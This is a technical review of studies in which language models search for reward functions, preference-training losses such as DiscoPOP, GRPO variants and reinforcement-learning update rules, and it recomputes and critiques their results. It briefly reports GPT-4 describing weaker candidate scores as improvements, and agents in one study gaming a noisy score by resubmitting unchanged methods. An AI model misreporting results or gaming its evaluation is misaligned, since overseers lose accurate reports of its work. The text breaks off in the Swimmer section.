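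Retraining the winners also showed how noisy the outer score was. The Panda interface scored 67% during the search but only 45% over ten new seeds with the same amount of training. The 67% was far too optimistic, as it was the highest score among 30 candidates, each tested on three seeds.

### The effect of feedback

To measure how much the search contributed, the researchers also had Claude write 30 interfaces per task without feedback and trained with each. The average success rate was 2.1% on the medium grid, 0.8% on the hard grid, 21.5% on the Go1 and 10.9% on the Panda arm. The best of the 30, a fairer comparison with the winner of a search, also fell far short of the evolved interface on all four tasks.

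This differs sharply from the BIRD result for Eureka, where feedback helped only when there were few candidates, so LIMEN's small budget may partly explain the difference. Two programs that must work together may also be harder to get right on the first attempt. However, the comparison on the hard grid again relies on the luckiest of five searches.

In one Go1 search, feedback led to a change in the reward. An early version scaled the robot's reward for being near its starting point by how upright it was. A later version removed that scaling, so a robot that was still wobbling could also get some reward for moving back. Success rose from 32% to 55%. The researchers credit the new reward structure, but the later interface also added observations, including the robot's position at two scales, and nobody tested the two changes separately. This is a general problem with joint search, because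 a reader who sees the score rise can't tell which program caused it.

### What a success rate leaves open

When the search includes observations, the outer score influences how much of the task the policy still has to learn. On the medium grid, the evolved observation includes the nearest free square where the object could go. On the hard grid, it includes a target that switches from the pyramid to the hexagon once the agent is holding the ball. The prompt told Claude to help the network learn and not to solve the task, but these programs do part of the planning.

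On the Panda arm, the evolved observation includes where the target will be up to 1.6 seconds later. The code can compute this because it has access to the simulator's formula for the target's path. A real robot following an unfamiliar object would have no such formula. Jaswal and colleagues acknowledge that LIMEN relies on privileged information from the simulator. F has no term for this, so candidates aren't penalised for using observations that would be impossible outside the simulator. The extra information didn't help here, since the reward-only search did better with the default observations. The researchers suspect that the evolved observation was too complex and suggest penalising its size, which they have not tried.

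To test whether the robot interfaces still worked when the task changed, they trained new policies under altered conditions. Doubling the force of the shoves cut the Go1's success rate from 50.3% to 17.8%. A faster target reduced the Panda's from 53.9% to 45.1%, and a wider path reduced it to 29.9%. The interfaces were thus still somewhat useful outside the exact conditions of the search, but the tests did not cover a robot that lacks the simulator's information.

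The rewards can also contain errors that F doesn't detect. The printed reward for the easy grid gives 10 points for picking up the pyramid and 1 point for facing it, minus a small penalty per step. The formula doesn't limit how often an agent can get the facing bonus, so an agent that faced the pyramid for 11 steps would get more points from facing it than from picking it up, and could still pick it up before the 80-step limit. The researchers claim that the reward preserves the correct optimal policy, but the formula gives a higher total to an agent that waits before picking up the pyramid.

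The medium and hard rewards have a similar bonus of half a point for being in position to put the object down. The agents still succeeded despite all this, and success rates don't measure delay. People rating videos would probably notice an agent that dawdled in front of a pyramid, but they would have much more trouble spotting an arm that had access to its target's future path, because on video it would look like good tracking.

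## DiscoPOP: loss functions for training language models on preferences

Eureka, REvolve and LIMEN search for rewards and leave the learner's loss unchanged. Lu and colleagues instead had GPT-4 write the loss for training a language model on answers that people have ranked. They named the loss they recommend DiscoPOP, short for Discovered Preference Optimization. Its formula implies that training starts by pushing the model towards the rejected answers.

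### From ranked answers to a loss

A preference dataset contains prompts with two answers each, one that a rater chose and one that the rater rejected. The standard way to use it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a reward model, which is a network that predicts raters' preferences, gives each answer a score r. Developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores without drifting too far from a reference model, a frozen copy of itself from before this stage. The penalty for drifting is a constant β times the KL divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities differ.

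This combined goal has an exact solution. For a prompt q and an answer y, the best policy is

π*(y|q) = π_ref(y|q) · exp(r(q, y)/β) / Z(q)

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(q) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(q, y) = β · log(π*(y|q)/π_ref(y|q)) + β · log Z(q)

Nobody can compute Z(q) in practice, because it sums over all possible answers. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. With w for the chosen answer and l for the rejected one,

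r(q, w) − r(q, l) = βρ, where ρ = log(π*(w|q)/π_ref(w|q)) − log(π*(l|q)/π_ref(l|q))

The difference in reward therefore depends only on the probabilities that two language models assign to two answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this to skip the reward model. It replaces π* with the model being trained and assumes that a rater picks w with probability σ(βρ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Maximizing the probability of the observed choices then means minimizing −log σ(βρ), which equals log(1 + e^(−βρ)).

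The number ρ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the chosen answer. It is 0 for every pair at the start, when the model and the reference are identical. At ρ = 1.6, the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one have grown about fivefold.

Replacing DPO's logarithmic loss with any other function f gives a training method that minimizes the average of f(βρ) over a fixed dataset. IPO (identity preference optimization) and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) are two well-known methods of this form. In the table, x stands for βρ.

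| Method | f(x) | Slope at x = 0 | Effect as x grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^(−x)) | −0.5 | The push fades but never stops |
| IPO | (x − 1)² | −2 | The push stops at 1 and then reverses |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − x) | −1 | The push stops at 1 |

All three slopes are negative at x = 0, so the methods start by raising x, which makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The functions are also convex, so they have no dips in which training could get stuck.

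### The search with GPT-4

GPT-4 had to return a Python function, a name for it and a short explanation of the idea. The function received the log-probabilities of both answers under both models. It could combine them in any way and compare different pairs in a batch, so the search covered more than functions of βρ. The prompt contained the code and scores of DPO, SLiC, IPO and KTO, another human-designed loss. It also included the value of β, which was 0.05.

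Each working candidate loss function was used to train a seven-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model for two passes through a small preference dataset, which took about half an hour on eight GPUs. The candidate's score was the trained model's result on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions on which GPT-4 grades a model's answers from 0 to 10.

Lu and colleagues published the log of one run, which contains 18 proposals. Four failed the automatic tests, and only one beat DPO's score of 7.8875. GPT-4 also described some results incorrectly. It wrote that a candidate with a score of 7.7375 had slightly outperformed DPO, and that an earlier candidate had beaten SLiC and IPO, although that candidate had scored below both.

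The one successful loss, PADLL, followed from a mistaken explanation. GPT-4 had proposed giving more weight to recent decisions, on the theory that they were better aligned with the current state of the model. But the code set the weights by a pair's position in its batch, which is unrelated to its age. Each GPU processed two pairs at a time, so the weights were 0.47 and 0.53. This was nearly the DPO loss halved, and the optimizer largely cancels such a change of scale. The weighted loss scored 7.872, slightly below DPO. GPT-4 described this as an increase, concluded that emphasizing recent samples could help, and made the weights depend on performance. That change produced PADLL, which scored 7.941.

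Performance Adaptive Decay Logistic Loss (PADLL) multiplies DPO's loss by 0.9 when ρ is zero or positive and by 0.45 when ρ is negative. These multipliers are fixed, so nothing decays despite the name. The loss gives half as much weight to pairs on which the model has shifted toward the rejected response, which could help if many of those pairs are mislabeled.

In a smaller experiment on image classification, GPT-4 did worse and failed to refine its ideas when it received no scores. Lu and colleagues report no such comparison for preference losses, so it is unknown how much the feedback contributed there.

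### The winner on MT-Bench and the other tests

Lu and colleagues catalogued seven of the best losses and tested them on three other tasks. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a GPT-4 model compares the trained model's answers to single instructions with GPT-4's own answers. In TL;DR, the trained model summarizes Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compares its summaries with ones that people preferred. The last two columns show how often the trained model won.

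| Loss | What it computes | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBAQL | Logistic and exponential terms, mixed by the variance of ρ in the batch | 7.978 | 10.68% | 84.71% |
| AQL | Logistic and hinge terms, mixed by ρ | 7.953 | 11.11% | 81.87% |
| PADLL | DPO's loss, halved for negative ρ | 7.941 | 14.07% | 88.54% |
| AQFL | Logistic and hinge terms, mixed by the distance of ρ from a batch statistic | 7.931 | 13.63% | 85.03% |
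| CELL | Equal parts logistic and exponential | 7.925 | 10.27% | 86.33% |
| DiscoPOP | Logistic for negative ρ, exponential for positive ρ | 7.916 | 13.21% | 87.63% |
| PFL | Logistic or hinge, depending on which answer is more probable | 7.900 | 8.15% | 79.84% |
| DPO | Logistic | 7.888 | 11.23% | 88.27% |
| SLiC | Hinge | 7.881 | 10.67% | 83.02% |
| KTO | Separate terms for chosen and rejected answers | 7.603 | 12.57% | 85.34% |

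"Logistic" here means DPO's function, "hinge" means SLiC's, and "exponential" means e^(−x).

DBAQL had the highest MT-Bench score in the search but scored below DPO on AlpacaEval. KTO had the lowest MT-Bench score by a wide margin, yet on AlpacaEval it beat DPO and four of the seven discovered losses. A high MT-Bench score was thus a poor predictor of a high AlpacaEval score, even though GPT-4 models judged both benchmarks.

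The likely reason is that the differences on MT-Bench were too small to be reliable. Lu and colleagues also scored Hugging Face's official DPO model, which was trained with the same recipe, and it got 7.810, 0.078 less than their own DPO model. DBAQL's lead over DPO was 0.090, and DiscoPOP's was only 0.028. Picking the highest of about 100 such scores favours candidates that scored well by chance.

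The code for DBAQL gives another reason to doubt its lead. The loss mixes a logistic and an exponential term according to the variance of ρ, but with two pairs per GPU, the code computes that variance from two numbers. If they differ by 4, the variance is 8 and the logistic term gets more than 99.9% of the weight. The loss is then DPO with β raised from 0.05 to about 0.056, which may have been the case for much of training.

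DiscoPOP ranked sixth of the seven finalists on MT-Bench. Lu and colleagues singled it out after seeing the results on the other tasks, where it and PADLL did consistently well, and they also cite its unconventional properties. Those tasks were therefore not strictly held out for the choice of DiscoPOP. Because Lu and colleagues tested seven finalists on them rather than 100 candidates, the selection effect should be smaller than on MT-Bench, but it isn't zero.

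DiscoPOP scored 1.98 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval, with a standard error of about one point on each result. The evidence is stronger when both are compared with the model from before preference training and the win rates are corrected for answer length. DiscoPOP's win rate was then 65.18% and DPO's was 63.34%, with standard errors of about 0.3 points. These standard errors cover only noise in judging the answers, not variation between training runs.

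On summaries, DPO did slightly better than DiscoPOP against the human-preferred versions, 88.27% to 87.63%. The remaining task was to train GPT-2, a much smaller model, to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier scored the reviews, so this was the only test without a GPT-4 judge. DiscoPOP scored somewhat higher than DPO at β values of 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1 while staying closer to the reference model. Overall, DiscoPOP looks competitive with DPO and sometimes better, though PADLL did about as well with a much simpler change.

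### The shape of the DiscoPOP loss

DiscoPOP mixes DPO's logistic function with an exponential:

f(x) = (1 − s) · log(1 + e^(−x)) + s · e^(−x), where s = σ(x/τ) and τ = 0.05

The weight s shifts the loss from the logistic term to the exponential term as x goes from negative to positive. Because τ is small, most of this shift happens when x is within 0.1 of zero. The values below are calculated from the formula, with ρ given for β = 0.05.

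| x | ρ | Weight s on the exponential | Loss f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.12 | −2.4 | 0.08 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 0.07 | 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The loss rises as x goes from −0.12 to 0.07, then falls. At x = 0, where training starts, the exponential term equals 1 and the logistic term equals 0.69. Increasing x shifts weight to the exponential, the larger term, which adds 1.53 to the slope. Both terms also fall as x increases, which subtracts 0.75. The slope at x = 0 is therefore about +0.78, compared with −0.5 for DPO. As a result, the first step of gradient descent makes the rejected answer more likely relative to the chosen one for every pair.

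Lu and colleagues noticed that the loss is non-convex, but they describe it as having "negative gradients" at the starting point, where the formula gives a positive slope. Two of the three versions of the formula they print also contain sign errors. The version above matches GPT-4's code, so the reversal comes from the loss GPT-4 wrote and not from a printing mistake.

A pair taken by itself would settle at the low point at x = −0.12. To escape in the right direction, it has to pass the peak at x = 0.07, where the odds of the chosen answer have grown about fourfold. Yet training with DiscoPOP usually works. Lu and colleagues suggest that the bump may act as a curriculum or add useful randomness, but they did not test either idea. Training may also work because the bump is small. An answer's log-probability is a sum over all its tokens, often hundreds of them, so updates driven by other pairs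 could easily shift ρ by more than 1.4. Pairs that cross the peak then keep moving right, and the rest stop at the low point.

The researchers examined whether the bump catches pairs with unreliable labels. On the film reviews, 1.35% of the training pairs lay between the low point and the peak. The sentiment scores of the two reviews in these pairs differed by 0.98 on average, compared with 3.90 for the other pairs, so the better review was harder to identify. This is consistent with the bump catching such pairs, but ambiguous pairs would probably stay close to zero under DPO as well. A comparison with DPO would show whether the bump makes any difference.

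Lu and colleagues' explanation for the exponential term is less convincing. They say that it emphasizes larger differences more strongly when the model already favours the chosen answer. But the exponential and logistic functions become nearly equal as x grows. At x = 3 they are 0.050 and 0.049. DiscoPOP is also almost the same as DPO when x is very negative, so its distinguishing features are the bump and a steeper slope just to the right of it.

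Surprisingly, of the four losses whose training records Lu and colleagues plot, DiscoPOP was the least accurate at ranking the chosen answer above the rejected one. The search selected losses only for the quality of the answers as judged by GPT-4, not for this accuracy.

### Failures at extreme values of β

DiscoPOP's curve is a fixed function of x, but x is β times ρ, so β determines how wide the bump is in ρ. At β = 0.05, the peak is at ρ = 1.4. At β = 0.01, it is at ρ = 7.2, where the odds of the chosen answer have grown more than a thousandfold, so crossing it by chance is much harder.

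Lu and colleagues found that training failed at β = 0.01 in the film review task. The model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews, although the preferred reviews in the training pairs were positive. The researchers suspect that it was caught in the low point on the left of the loss curve, and the calculation supports this explanation.

Training also failed at β = 2.5 and above. The loss jumped, dropped to zero and then produced invalid numbers. Lu and colleagues suspect large gradients around the bump and propose limiting the gradient's size. Another possible cause is numerical overflow in the code. If x falls below about −89, e^(−x) is too large for the computer's standard number format and becomes infinite. The weight s is zero there, and multiplying zero by infinity gives an invalid number. At β = 5, this happens once ρ falls below about −18. If overflow is the cause, limiting the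 gradient would not help, and the code would have to avoid computing the exponential for such values of x.

The formula with τ corrects GPT-4's code, which computed the weight as σ(ρ), without β. This equals σ(βρ/0.05) when β = 0.05, but at any other β the curve would change shape. Every candidate was trained with β = 0.05, so the search gave GPT-4 no feedback on whether its losses worked at other values. Five of the seven losses had this kind of flaw, and PFL's code did not use β at all. Lu and colleagues rewrote them before the film review experiment.

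### A search that rules out the reversal

Jakob Foerster, one of Lu's co-authors, also took part in a search for preference losses that did not use a language model to write them. Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, started from the RLHF goal and replaced the KL divergence with a broader family of distance measures. The derivation goes through as before, except that another increasing function, h, takes the place of the logarithm. Training then maximizes the average of

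g(β · [h(π(w)) − h(π_ref(w)) − h(π(l)) + h(π_ref(l))])

where g is also an increasing function. If h is the logarithm and g is log σ, this is DPO.

The search tunes g and h, two small neural networks with 126 hidden units each. Their weights cannot be negative and their building blocks are all increasing functions, so each network's output can only rise as its input rises. A higher probability for the chosen answer therefore always improves the objective. No setting of the weights can produce DiscoPOP's wrong-way start, a guarantee that GPT-4's code lacked.

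In each step, Alfano and colleagues' search makes 256 slightly altered versions of the objective, trains an agent with each, and moves the weights towards the versions that did well. One step thus uses more than twice as many training runs as the whole DiscoPOP search. They could do this many runs because their agents were simulated robots rather than language models. The simulator also provided the true reward, so they did not need a model as judge.

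The researchers then studied how the discovered objectives behaved. Unlike the human-designed methods, these objectives kept pushing the model towards the chosen behaviour long after it had become more likely than the rejected one. They used this observation to design a new objective for language models by hand, and report that it significantly outperformed existing methods.

### Searching for better versions of GRPO

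By 2026 much of this work had moved from fixed preference pairs to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The usual starting point is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each one a reward r. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages:

A = (r − μ) / σ_g

Here μ and σ_g are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If one of eight answers is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the right answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If four are right, the advantages are 1 and −1. Like PPO, GRPO limits each update by clipping the ratio of the model's current probabilities to those from when it wrote the answers.

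Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, had Gemini 3 Pro evolve this algorithm. Their system, POISE, keeps an archive of every variant with its code, its scores and a written diagnosis of what went right or wrong. Each variant trained a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. The outer score was a weighted average over six mathematics benchmarks. The search tested 63 variants, and the best one, VM-AV-GRPO, raised the average from 47.8 to 52.5.

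Most of that gain comes from a few problems. On AIME25, a competition set of 30 problems, the model solved five more problems at least once in 32 attempts, raising its share from 26.7% to 43.3%. Given the score's weights, those five problems account for about 3.3 of the 4.6 points. The reported score also guided the search, and the researchers report no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much of the gain would hold up on a held-out task or with a different seed.

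The winner descends from BN-GRPO, which scored 44.2, well below GRPO. Xia and colleagues point out that a greedy search, which keeps only the highest scorers, would have dropped BN-GRPO. In 11 of 21 comparable rounds, the best later variant did not come from the highest-scoring parent. This may support the case against greedy search, but noise would produce the same pattern, because some low scores are just bad luck. The researchers describe this evidence as retrospective and not causal.

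The researchers present "analytic-variance scaling" as the breakthrough that led to the winner, AV-GRPO. It replaces σ_g with the square root of the mean squared reward minus the squared mean, which is another formula for the standard deviation. AV-GRPO therefore scales rewards in the same way as GRPO, apart from small safeguards against dividing by zero. Its parent, BN-GRPO, had used one scale for the whole batch, so the change mostly restored the original rule. The same proposal also made the format penalty stricter and reduced a bonus for varied outputs. The researchers attribute the gain to the whole set of changes, and the algebra suggests that analytic-variance scaling contributed little.

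VM-AV-GRPO computes the mean and standard deviation only from answers in the correct format and gives the rest a fixed penalty. It also divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length relative to the average, so a wrong answer twice as long as average gets half the penalty. This gives the model a reason to write at length when it is likely to be wrong. The outer score counts only correct answers, so it does not penalize this.

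In another run, Xia and colleagues told the system to favour shorter answers without losing accuracy. Six of the ten new variants produced shorter answers, though another more than doubled their length. The best variant reduced the average length by 29% and still raised the overall score to 51.7. It rewards brevity only among correct answers, and more strongly on problems the model usually solves.

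In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on GRPO by simplifying it. The model searched for changes to a GRPO training program under a fixed time limit. It dropped the ratio and the clipping and kept only the comparison with the group's average reward. After some tuning of the settings, the simplified version reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course that had set the same task. Some of this small lead may come from the tuning.

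People reached a similar conclusion by removing parts of GRPO. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) reports that training stayed stable without the ratio and clipping, and that the simplified loss beat GRPO on 17 of 27 tasks. But training became unstable without negative feedback on wrong answers or without the comparison within the group. The finding that clipping is unnecessary is easier to trust than any one of POISE's additions because two separate lines of work support it. Each line of work's results apply to its own training set-up, and the human-led study did not include larger models.

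### When the loss is only one part

Some newer systems let a language model change almost everything about training. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) evolves the code and data for training a 30-billion-parameter model, including how to build the data and in what proportions to mix it. Because the search covers the whole training recipe, its results are weak evidence of whether language models can design a good loss.

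In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 wrote complete programs to reduce faults in small language models, such as deception or flattery. A program could use a new loss, new data or both. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. But these results are for whole methods, so they don't show how much the loss contributed.

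Their set-up addresses two weaknesses of the DiscoPOP search. The outer score combines three to five benchmarks and is zero unless performance improves on every one. When the researchers used only one benchmark, the gains did not generalize, which is consistent with DBAQL's fall from first place on MT-Bench to below DPO on AlpacaEval. They also used the unseen benchmark to choose the method for their final tests, then judged that method with a separate audit they had not used to make any choices.

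Each agent also had to describe its method, including the loss, before training. A separate model compared the description with the code and rejected the method if they differed significantly. A check like this might have caught GPT-4's confusion between a pair's age and its position in the batch, but it would not by itself catch a correctly described loss that starts by pushing in the wrong direction.

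Chen and colleagues also found agents exploiting noise in the outer score. They excluded 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs for cheating, and one common form was resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a better score.

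## Evolving learning rules with the standard parts forbidden

DiscoPOP and the new versions of GRPO stayed close to human-written losses, which is not surprising, since the language models started from them. To try to prevent this, Sygkounas and colleagues applied REvolve's evolutionary scheme to complete update rules and told the model not to use the mechanisms behind most standard algorithms. The search produced two algorithms that learn by planning inside a learned model of the environment. They beat PPO and SAC on a few tasks and fall far behind on others.

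### The ban and the prompts

The search excludes actor-critic structures, temporal-difference errors and bootstrapped values. That rules out PPO, SAC and DQN, each of which depends on at least one of them. The opening prompt specifies a completely new algorithm and also excludes evolutionary optimization, cross-entropy methods, imitation learning and policy gradients, which raise the probability of actions that turned out well.

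The model first writes a short proposal with a name, a core idea and the mathematics. Given another prompt, it then turns the proposal into a Python class. The policy network stays fixed at two layers of 256 units, but a learning rule may add other networks and train them in any way. Each rule must work both for tasks with a few discrete actions and for tasks with continuous ones.

The outer score measures only how well the trained agents perform, so it does not penalize a rule for using a forbidden mechanism.

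### The search over complete rules

As in REvolve's reward search, a new rule joins its island if its fitness is at least the island's average. The mutations are much larger than REvolve's. A macro mutation rewrites one major mechanism and leaves the rest of the program unchanged. The model receives the rule's fitness, its error messages and a record of its losses, gradient sizes, parameter sizes and returns, and has to justify the rewrite by pointing to failures in this feedback.

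The choice of two parent rules for crossover takes into account how different their code is, measured by Levenshtein distance (the number of single-character edits needed to turn one program into the other). A weight α sets how much this distance counts. The best fitness was about 0.50 with α at 0, about 0.56 with α at 1, and between 0.65 and 0.69 with α at 0.5, the setting used in the main experiments.

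Levenshtein distance is a crude measure of how much two learning rules differ. Renaming a variable throughout a program can take hundreds of edits without changing what the program computes, while a single edit that replaces a minus sign with a plus can reverse the loss. The middle setting may still be best, but the main experiments had only two searches per language model, which is few for comparing settings.

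To compute a rule's fitness, the researchers train agents with it on five tasks, using five random seeds per task. They take each agent's best evaluation during training, average over the seeds, and rescale the result to between 0 and 1. The fitness is the mean over the tasks. The upper limit of the scale is a return of 200 on LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, and −110 on MountainCar, where the agent rocks an underpowered car up a hill. These are the usual thresholds for calling the tasks solved, and a rule gets no extra credit for exceeding them.

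The search ran for 10 generations with 24 new rules in each, at about 30 hours per generation on four A100 GPUs. Sygkounas and colleagues do not make clear, even in their appendix, whether 24 is the total or the number per island. In REvolve, the corresponding number was a total of 16 new rewards, which Hazra and colleagues spread over 13 islands. The computing time also suggests a total, because 24 rules need 600 training runs, which leaves 12 minutes of GPU time for each run of up to a million steps. If every island had 24 new rules, each run would have even less time.

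The researchers ran searches with GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, using two random seeds. Some runs scored far lower than the others and had no competitive algorithms in the final generation, so the researchers excluded them from further analysis. The two published algorithms therefore come from the remaining runs.

### CG-FPD, a policy that copies its planner

CG-FPD stands for "Confidence-Guided Forward Policy Distillation" in the main text but "Cross-Entropy Guided Fractal Plan Distillation" in the appendix. The appendix name describes the method better, although nothing in the procedure is fractal. During training, a planner works out good actions and the policy learns to imitate them. At test time, the policy acts without the planner.

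The planner needs a model of the environment, so CG-FPD turns each observation into a list of features and trains one network to predict how an action will change them. Two more networks predict the reward and whether the episode will end. The features come partly from a slowly updated copy of the policy, which keeps the prediction targets from shifting too quickly.

At each update, CG-FPD then does the following:

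1. It samples a set of short action sequences centred on what the policy would currently do.
2. It uses the learned model to predict where each sequence leads.
3. It gives each sequence a score S.
4. It moves the sampling towards the high-scoring sequences and repeats this a few times. This is the cross-entropy method.
5. It averages the first actions of the resulting sequences, with more weight on those that scored higher.
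6. It trains the policy to output this average.

The score is

S = Σ [γ_t · r̂_t + λ_s · (1 − d̂_t)] − λ_c · P

where r̂ is the predicted reward and d̂ is the predicted chance that the episode ends. The factor γ_t gives less weight to rewards that the agent may not survive to collect. P penalizes sequences whose predicted features are inconsistent, and λ_s and λ_c are constants.

In step 5, each sequence gets a weight proportional to exp(S/τ). Suppose two sequences score 2 and 1, their first actions are 0.5 and −0.5, and τ is 1. The weights are then 0.73 and 0.27, so the policy learns to output the weighted average of the first actions, 0.23. If both sequences had the same score, it would learn to output 0, even if going either way was good and standing still was bad. The repeated sampling in step 4 should make such ties less common. Using only the first action limits the effect of model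 errors, which accumulate along a sequence.

On MountainCar, the scoring formula as printed favours plans that avoid the goal. The planner uses a normalized reward, which subtracts the median reward and divides by the typical deviation from it. The agent gets −1 at every step until it reaches the goal, so the median is −1 and ordinary steps get a normalized reward of 0. Delay therefore does not lower a plan's score, and the λ_s term adds a bonus for every step on which the episode is likely to continue. Reaching the goal ends the episode, and with it these bonuses.

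Yet MountainCar is one of CG-FPD's best tasks, so a reader can understand every term in this score and still mispredict the agent's behaviour. The tuned λ_s may be close to zero, or the agent may learn to reach the goal through one of the many auxiliary losses, which reward things like smooth and varied actions.

### DF-CWP-CP, a policy trained through its own predictions

DF-CWP-CP also has two full names, which begin with "Differentiable Forward" in the main text and "Dual-Flow" in the appendix, and both end with "Controllability Prior". The method calculates how to change the policy's weights to improve the predicted future, instead of sampling plans and copying the best.

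Its networks predict the next observation, the reward and whether the episode will end. Each prediction comes with a confidence between 0 and 1, and the three confidences are multiplied to give c. If each is 0.9, c is 0.73. Starting from a real state, the algorithm lets the policy choose an action, predicts the next state, and repeats this for a few steps. At each step it computes

o = c · (r̂ − λ_d · d̂) − λ_r · (1 − c)

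A step scores well if the model confidently predicts that the reward will be high and the episode will not end. The last term penalizes uncertainty, which discourages the policy from exploiting errors in the model. The algorithm applies tanh to o to keep it between −1 and 1, then takes a discounted average over the steps. Every operation is differentiable, so training can adjust the policy's weights directly to raise the average.

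The controllability term adds a bonus when a small change in the action would greatly change the squashed score, which gives the policy something to learn from when predicted rewards are the same everywhere. Other terms stop the policy from changing too abruptly by comparing it with two running averages of its past weights, one fast and one slow. The planning part of the loss starts small and grows, so the model has time to become useful first.

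The tanh squashing may explain part of the algorithm's poor result on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The algorithm's return of 2,104 over 1,000 steps is about 2.1 per step, while SAC earned about 5. If the predicted rewards are in the simulator's own units, that difference would raise the squashed score by only 0.03, because tanh(2.1) is already 0.97. Sygkounas and colleagues did not test this explanation, though the experiment would be easy to run.

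### Results on ten tasks

The search used the first five tasks in the table. The other five were not used to choose the rules. The fourth column shows DQN for tasks with discrete actions and SAC for tasks with continuous actions. Higher scores are better for every task, including those with negative scores.

| Task | In the search | PPO | DQN or SAC | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
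| CartPole | Yes | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| LunarLander | Yes | 246.6 | 250.1 | 241.2 | 260.6 |
| MountainCar | Yes | −128.1 | −147.8 | −105.8 | −108.7 |
| Acrobot | Yes | −63.5 | −61.9 | −90.6 | −78.7 |
| HalfCheetah | Yes | 1,579 | 4,989 | 2,408 | 2,104 |
| Reacher | No | −3.15 | −2.05 | −2.67 | −5.43 |
| Swimmer | No | 95.0 | 87.8 | 247.5 | 219.8 |
| Inverted Pendulum | No | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
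| Walker2d | No | 3,163 | 4,595 | 1,604 | 1,298 |
| Pusher | No | −25.5 | −25.5 | −27.2 | −39.9 |

Sygkounas and colleagues call the evolved algorithms competitive with the baselines. That is fair for CG-FPD against PPO, which it beats on four tasks, loses to on four and ties on two. Compared with the best baseline on each task, CG-FPD wins only on MountainCar and Swimmer. DF-CWP-CP wins on those two and on LunarLander, where its lead is smaller than the variation between its own seeds.

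Both algorithms do badly on Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot. CG-FPD reaches about half of PPO's return and a third of SAC's. Both also do worse than PPO and DQN on Acrobot, where the agent has to swing a jointed arm upright. That result is harder to excuse because the search used Acrobot to select the rules.

The table also gives PPO and SAC identical scores on Pusher, down to the standard deviation, which may be a copying error. The appendix describes a hopping robot that does not appear in the results and leaves out Pusher, which does appear there.

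### Best checkpoints and later tuning

Each score in the table comes from the best checkpoint of each training run. The researchers evaluated agents every 5,000 steps, which gives 200 checkpoints to choose from in a run of a million steps. They then tested the chosen checkpoint again over 100 episodes, so one lucky evaluation should not distort the result much. They treated the baselines the same way.

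Scoring algorithms by their best checkpoint ignores later collapses, which makes the evolved algorithms look better than they are because they are unstable. Sygkounas and colleagues report that performance fluctuates on most tasks and that agents often don't sustain it to the end of training. The prompts included instructions to make learning stable, but the fitness score rewarded the best checkpoint, so the search found algorithms that did well at that point. This may not matter to someone who can save every checkpoint and test it in a simulator, but it would be a serious problem for a robot that has to keep learning while it works.

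After the search, a language model proposed a sensible range for each of an evolved rule's numerical settings, and the researchers tuned the rule before the final comparison. They report the best tuned result for each environment, which suggests that the settings could differ between tasks. If so, Swimmer and Walker2d were used for tuning, even though they were held out during the evolution.

The appendix describes no such tuning for the baselines PPO, SAC, DQN and A2C, an older actor-critic method. According to the appendix, all methods shared a policy network and optimizer settings so that differences would come from the update rule. This controls for the size of the policy, but not for a search over the other settings that only the evolved rules received.

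Results from other software suggest that some of the baselines were weak. *Tianshou* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a reinforcement learning library that keeps settings as consistent as possible across algorithms and adds known implementation tricks. Its published scores, in Tianshou's *Benchmark*, are the best average returns within a million steps, which is close to the measure used here. *XuanCe* (2023) reports results from another library.

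| Task and method | Sygkounas and colleagues | Tianshou | XuanCe |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 1,579 | 5,784 | 4,779 |
| HalfCheetah, SAC | 4,989 | 12,139 | – |
| Walker2d, PPO | 3,163 | 3,589 | 3,818 |
| Walker2d, SAC | 4,595 | 5,007 | – |
| Swimmer, PPO | 95.0 | 66.7 | 102.2 |
| Swimmer, SAC | 87.8 | 44.4 | 74.1 |

CG-FPD beats the PPO baseline on HalfCheetah but would clearly lose to either library's PPO. According to Tianshou, however, such tables cannot prove which implementation is better, and the versions of the simulated tasks also differ. The baseline's score is also in line with those of older implementations, which were between about 1,670 and 1,800. It looks like an ordinary untuned PPO, which is a reasonable baseline only if the rival is also untuned.

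### The Swimmer result

The study's most impressive score is on Swimmer, a task in which a chain of three rods has to swim forwards for 1,000 steps. Three of the four outside scores for PPO and SAC in the table are lower than the ones Sygkounas and colleagues report, and the fourth, XuanCe's PPO, is only slightly higher. But standard algorithms fail on this task for a known reason. *Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Swimmer* (Franceschetti, Lacoux and colleagues, 2022) traced the failure to the discount factor γ.

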